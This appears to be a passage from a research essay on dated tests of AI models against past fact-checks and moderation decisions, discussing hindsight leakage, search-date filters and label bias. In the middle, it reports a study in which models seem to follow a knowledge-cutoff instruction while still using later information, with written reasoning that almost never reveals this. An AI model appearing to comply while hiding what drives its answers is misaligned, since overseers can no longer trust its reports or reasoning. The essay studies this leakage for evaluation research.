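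The wording of the instruction also matters. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used questions from the same collection. With a plain instruction, GPT-4o chose the right answer to 50.5% of the questions about indirect effects. Telling it to think step by step cut this to 25.1%, perhaps because the model brought up later facts while reasoning. It got 66.4% right when told to restate the cutoff date first and then recall relevant facts with their years.

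On a looser measure that both studies used, the same plain instruction worked on GPT-4o 14.4% of the time in the first study and 56.7% in the second. Asai and colleagues kept only questions that every model answered correctly without a cutoff, so success rates seem to depend heavily on the choice of questions.

A model told to ignore what it learned after a certain date can also appear to obey while still benefiting from that knowledge. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 477 questions from forecasting competitions. The answers to 201 questions dated from before any of the models' training ended, and the answers to the other 276 came after all of it had ended. Without special instructions, the models did better on the older questions. Telling them to use only knowledge from before January 2023 should have removed this advantage, but 52% of it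 remained. The instruction removed 91% of the advantage on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, so it may also work poorly in tests of election claims.

To check whether the older questions were simply easier, Li and colleagues compared two models on questions settled in late 2024, after GPT-5.1's training data ended but, by their account, before DeepSeek-V3.2's did. DeepSeek did better on these, with a Brier score of 0.136 against GPT-5.1's 0.204. On questions settled after both models' training data ended, DeepSeek did slightly worse (0.23 against 0.21). This is good evidence of leakage, though it comes from one pair of models.

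Reading the model's reasoning would not have revealed the problem, because more than 98% of the written explanations didn't mention later events. Models trained to reason at length mentioned them least often, yet kept more of the advantage. This seems to conflict with *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, in which two reasoning models did far better than ordinary ones on questions like the Olympics one. But that study checked whether the model avoided the later answer, whereas Li and colleagues measured whether its forecasts were suspiciously accurate. A model could learn to avoid the later answer and still retain the information that makes its forecasts too accurate.

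Models are also poor at recalling what the official position was in a given year. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* tested models on medical guidelines that had changed once, asking whether they agreed with the old and new recommendations in each year from 2000 to 2026. Correct answers would switch from the old recommendation to the new one in the year the guideline changed. GPT-5's answers did this in 3.64% of cases. They switched at the wrong time in another 5.45%, favoured the new recommendation in every year in 12.73%, and followed no consistent pattern in 78.18%.

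These percentages imply that there were only 55 cases, and a model had to answer all 54 questions correctly to pass each one. A model that was right 95% of the time, with independent mistakes, would pass about 6% of cases. Still, GPT-5 also did poorly on single questions about old guidelines, answering 37.7% correctly compared with 79.7% for current ones. The better of two sets of search tools raised the first figure to 51.9%. In both tasks, the model had to remember or find the old guideline, so supplying it in the file, as a dated test does, should help a great deal.

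### Finding the evidence of an earlier date

Compiling the file is difficult because a web search that excludes anything published after, say, February 2021 can still return later information. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested such date filters on about 390 settled forecasting questions. For 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page contained major information from after the cutoff. At least one page revealed the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. Leakage was worst for cutoffs in 2021 and 2022, when more than 46% of the pages contained later information.

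Some of these pages were old but had been updated, such as a missile database first published in 2017 that listed launches up to 2023. Others showed recent headlines beside an old article. Even an omission could reveal the answer, as when a history of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war.

Strong leaks greatly improved accuracy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.242 when given pages with no later information, about the same as with no pages, and 0.108 when given pages with strong leaks. This experiment used only questions for which a page had revealed the answer, so the average effect over all questions would be smaller.

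The order of search results can still reflect later events after later text has been removed. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) found that a search for "October 7", limited to pages from before 2022, favoured articles about conflict in the Middle East, even though the date became associated with that conflict only after the Hamas attack of 2023. Similarly, a search for early articles about the Wuhan laboratory may favour those that later proved important. El Lahib and colleagues recommend using copies of web pages saved at the time, though they did not test how well this works. A random sample of saved pages on the subject would avoid some of the bias, but would include many irrelevant pages.

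Adding newer evidence usually improves fact-checking, but it can invalidate a comparison with labels assigned in the past. *CAAFC* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) describes a fact-checking system that retrieves evidence from both the date of a claim and the present. Given this evidence, three models all disagreed with the stored label on 375 claims across three datasets. One claim was that the US Surgeon General had "previously said" masks did not protect the public from the coronavirus. The stored label was "true", but the models called the claim false after reading a 2021 article explaining that officials had reversed their advice. The models were wrong because the Surgeon General did say this in February 2020, before the advice changed.

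Eldifrawi and colleagues treated such cases as faulty data and removed them, after which their system's accuracy on one dataset, AVeriTeC, rose from 78% to 88%. Removing 57 wrong answers from a test of 500 claims produces the same rise, so the higher score is not evidence that the system makes better judgements. Many of the 375 labels may well have been out of date, and three people who checked 100 of them mostly preferred the newer evidence. A dated test would keep these claims and record a separate status for each date.

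Researchers could also estimate a claim's status at a given date from the scientific papers published by then. Cheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, tried something similar for high-temperature superconductivity, where physicists have disagreed for decades about why some materials lose all electrical resistance at unusually high temperatures. Models read the abstracts of highly cited papers from 1950 to 2025 and scored each one from 0 to 5 for how strongly it supported each of nine explanations. The total scores showed that one early explanation, based on vibrations in the material, lost its dominance as researchers discovered new kinds of superconductor.

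For a health claim, this method could show roughly when opinion shifted without relying on a model's recall of the date. But Cheng and colleagues selected the top 10% of papers from each year by long-term citations, which reintroduces hindsight, because a paper that looked minor when it appeared may have become famous later. The number of supportive papers is also only a rough guide to the strength of the evidence, and in the first months of a pandemic there may be too few papers to count.

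### Three partial remedies

One way to reduce hindsight is to use a model whose training text ends before the date of the test. Older models like this exist, but they are much weaker than current ones, so differences in their answers could come from lower ability as well as less hindsight. A company could train a stronger model on old text alone, but this would be expensive, and the text would need careful checking because pages with early dates can contain later edits. The official cutoff is also only a rough guide to what information a model has learned. In the study of medical guidelines, accuracy declined gradually for newer guidelines rather than dropping suddenly at each model's cutoff.

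Researchers could also disguise the claim by changing the names of the virus, the city and the laboratory. A capable model may still recognise the case, so they should ask it afterwards what event the file describes and discard the result if it guesses correctly. Removing more detail would disguise the case better but might also remove evidence. For example, the distance between Wuhan and the bats carrying the virus's closest known relatives matters to the argument about the virus's origin, but it also makes the case easy to recognise.

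The cleanest approach is to use claims that are still unresolved, because no model can have read the outcome in advance. Researchers would save the evidence, the rules and the models' answers now, then score the models' probabilities once the outcomes are known. But some disputes take many years to settle, if they ever do, and companies will have replaced the models by then. Researchers could score the models' actions immediately by comparing them with each claim's current status.

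### Remembering only the vindicated claims

People remember the claims about airborne spread, myocarditis and menstrual changes partly because officials turned out to be wrong about them. Far fewer articles revisit the claim that 5G masts caused COVID-19, which was always false. A test built from well-known controversies will therefore make almost any past platform rule look too strict.

Suppose a platform labelled 200 claims false in early 2021 and 10 of them later gained serious support. If researchers tested only those 10, the platform would appear wrong every time, although only 5% of its labels had this problem. A model that never labelled anything would get a perfect score on the 10 but miss the other 190 falsehoods. Even 5% may be too many, but researchers need to include all 200 claims to weigh those 10 labels against the falsehoods a more cautious model would miss.

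Collections of fact-checks have the opposite bias, because fact-checkers mostly write about claims they suspect are false, so a very strict rule scores well on them. In FACTors, one of the datasets that Eldifrawi and colleagues used, only 221 of 5,000 test claims were rated true. After the researchers merged "misleading" and "partially true" with "false", a program that called every claim false would have been right 92.6% of the time, compared with 87.0% for their own system before they removed any claims.

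Choosing claims by a fixed rule avoids both biases. The sample should also include posts the platform left alone, since otherwise nobody can count the falsehoods it missed.

### Studies that use archived decisions

No published study appears to have run a dated test of current models on a platform's misinformation decisions, or to have compared models with those decisions as the standing of the claims changed. Several studies have compared models with other kinds of past decisions.

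The closest recent comparison is a study of Bluesky by Majumdar and colleagues, which compared models with the labels the platform applied in 2025. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, the researchers judged 2.7% unsafe. Bluesky had caught about one in eight of these. Gemini 3.5, given the platform's policy, caught two-thirds, though nearly half of the posts it flagged were safe. Among posts that Bluesky had labelled, the researchers considered about 16% safe. Treating Bluesky's decisions as the correct answers would have counted a model's correct flags as errors whenever the platform had missed an unsafe post. A dated test of misinformation needs an independent standard for the same reason. Bluesky does not publish the detailed rules its human moderators use, so the researchers used rules from a company that supplies Bluesky's automated labels instead. None of the nine labels they studied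 covers misinformation.

*The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) used 4.3 million moderation actions from 24 Reddit communities, ending in November 2022. Moderators had disagreed with each other or with automated tools in about one case in seven. The researchers gave six models a community's description and rules and asked whether to remove a comment. They counted the last recorded action as correct. The best model had a macro F1 of about 0.61 where human moderators had agreed and 0.51, close to guessing, where they had overruled one another. The models did not see the rest of the conversation, and the last moderator to act was not necessarily right. Still, the results suggest that models agree least with past decisions in disputed cases, where a comparison would be most interesting.

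An older study shows why the rules need dates too. *Watch Your Language* (Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 on comments from 95 Reddit communities that moderators had removed or left up in 2016 and 2017. The model matched the moderators 64% of the time in the median community. But the researchers collected the rules years later, so they could have marked the model wrong for correctly applying a rule that did not exist when the moderators made their decisions. A model update in 2023 also reduced the typical share of removed comments that the model caught from 63% to 40%, with no change to the prompts or the comments.

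A model may agree closely with an archive of past platform decisions simply because it has learned to copy them. In *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing*, Yadav, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied tweets that Twitter had withheld in Germany, France, India, Turkey or Russia between 2011 and 2020. Without training on these decisions, GPT-4o scored about 53 out of 100 at predicting them, while much smaller models trained on them scored about 93. Some of the withheld tweets were hateful and others were political, so a model could score well by reproducing unjustified censorship. The archive was also incomplete, because some tweets had disappeared before the researchers could collect them.

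A platform's enforcement can also differ from its written rules. *A Large-Scale Comparative Study of Accurate COVID-19 Information versus Misinformation* (2023) found that almost 70% of the tweets it classed as misinformation about the virus's origin were still online, compared with about half of those promoting conspiracy theories. Users may have deleted some of the missing tweets themselves. A model that removed every post about the virus's origin covered by Twitter's rules could therefore match the rules and still be much stricter than Twitter was. To compare a model with Facebook's moderators, and not just with its published policy, researchers would need the company's records of individual posts and the internal guidance its moderators used at the time.
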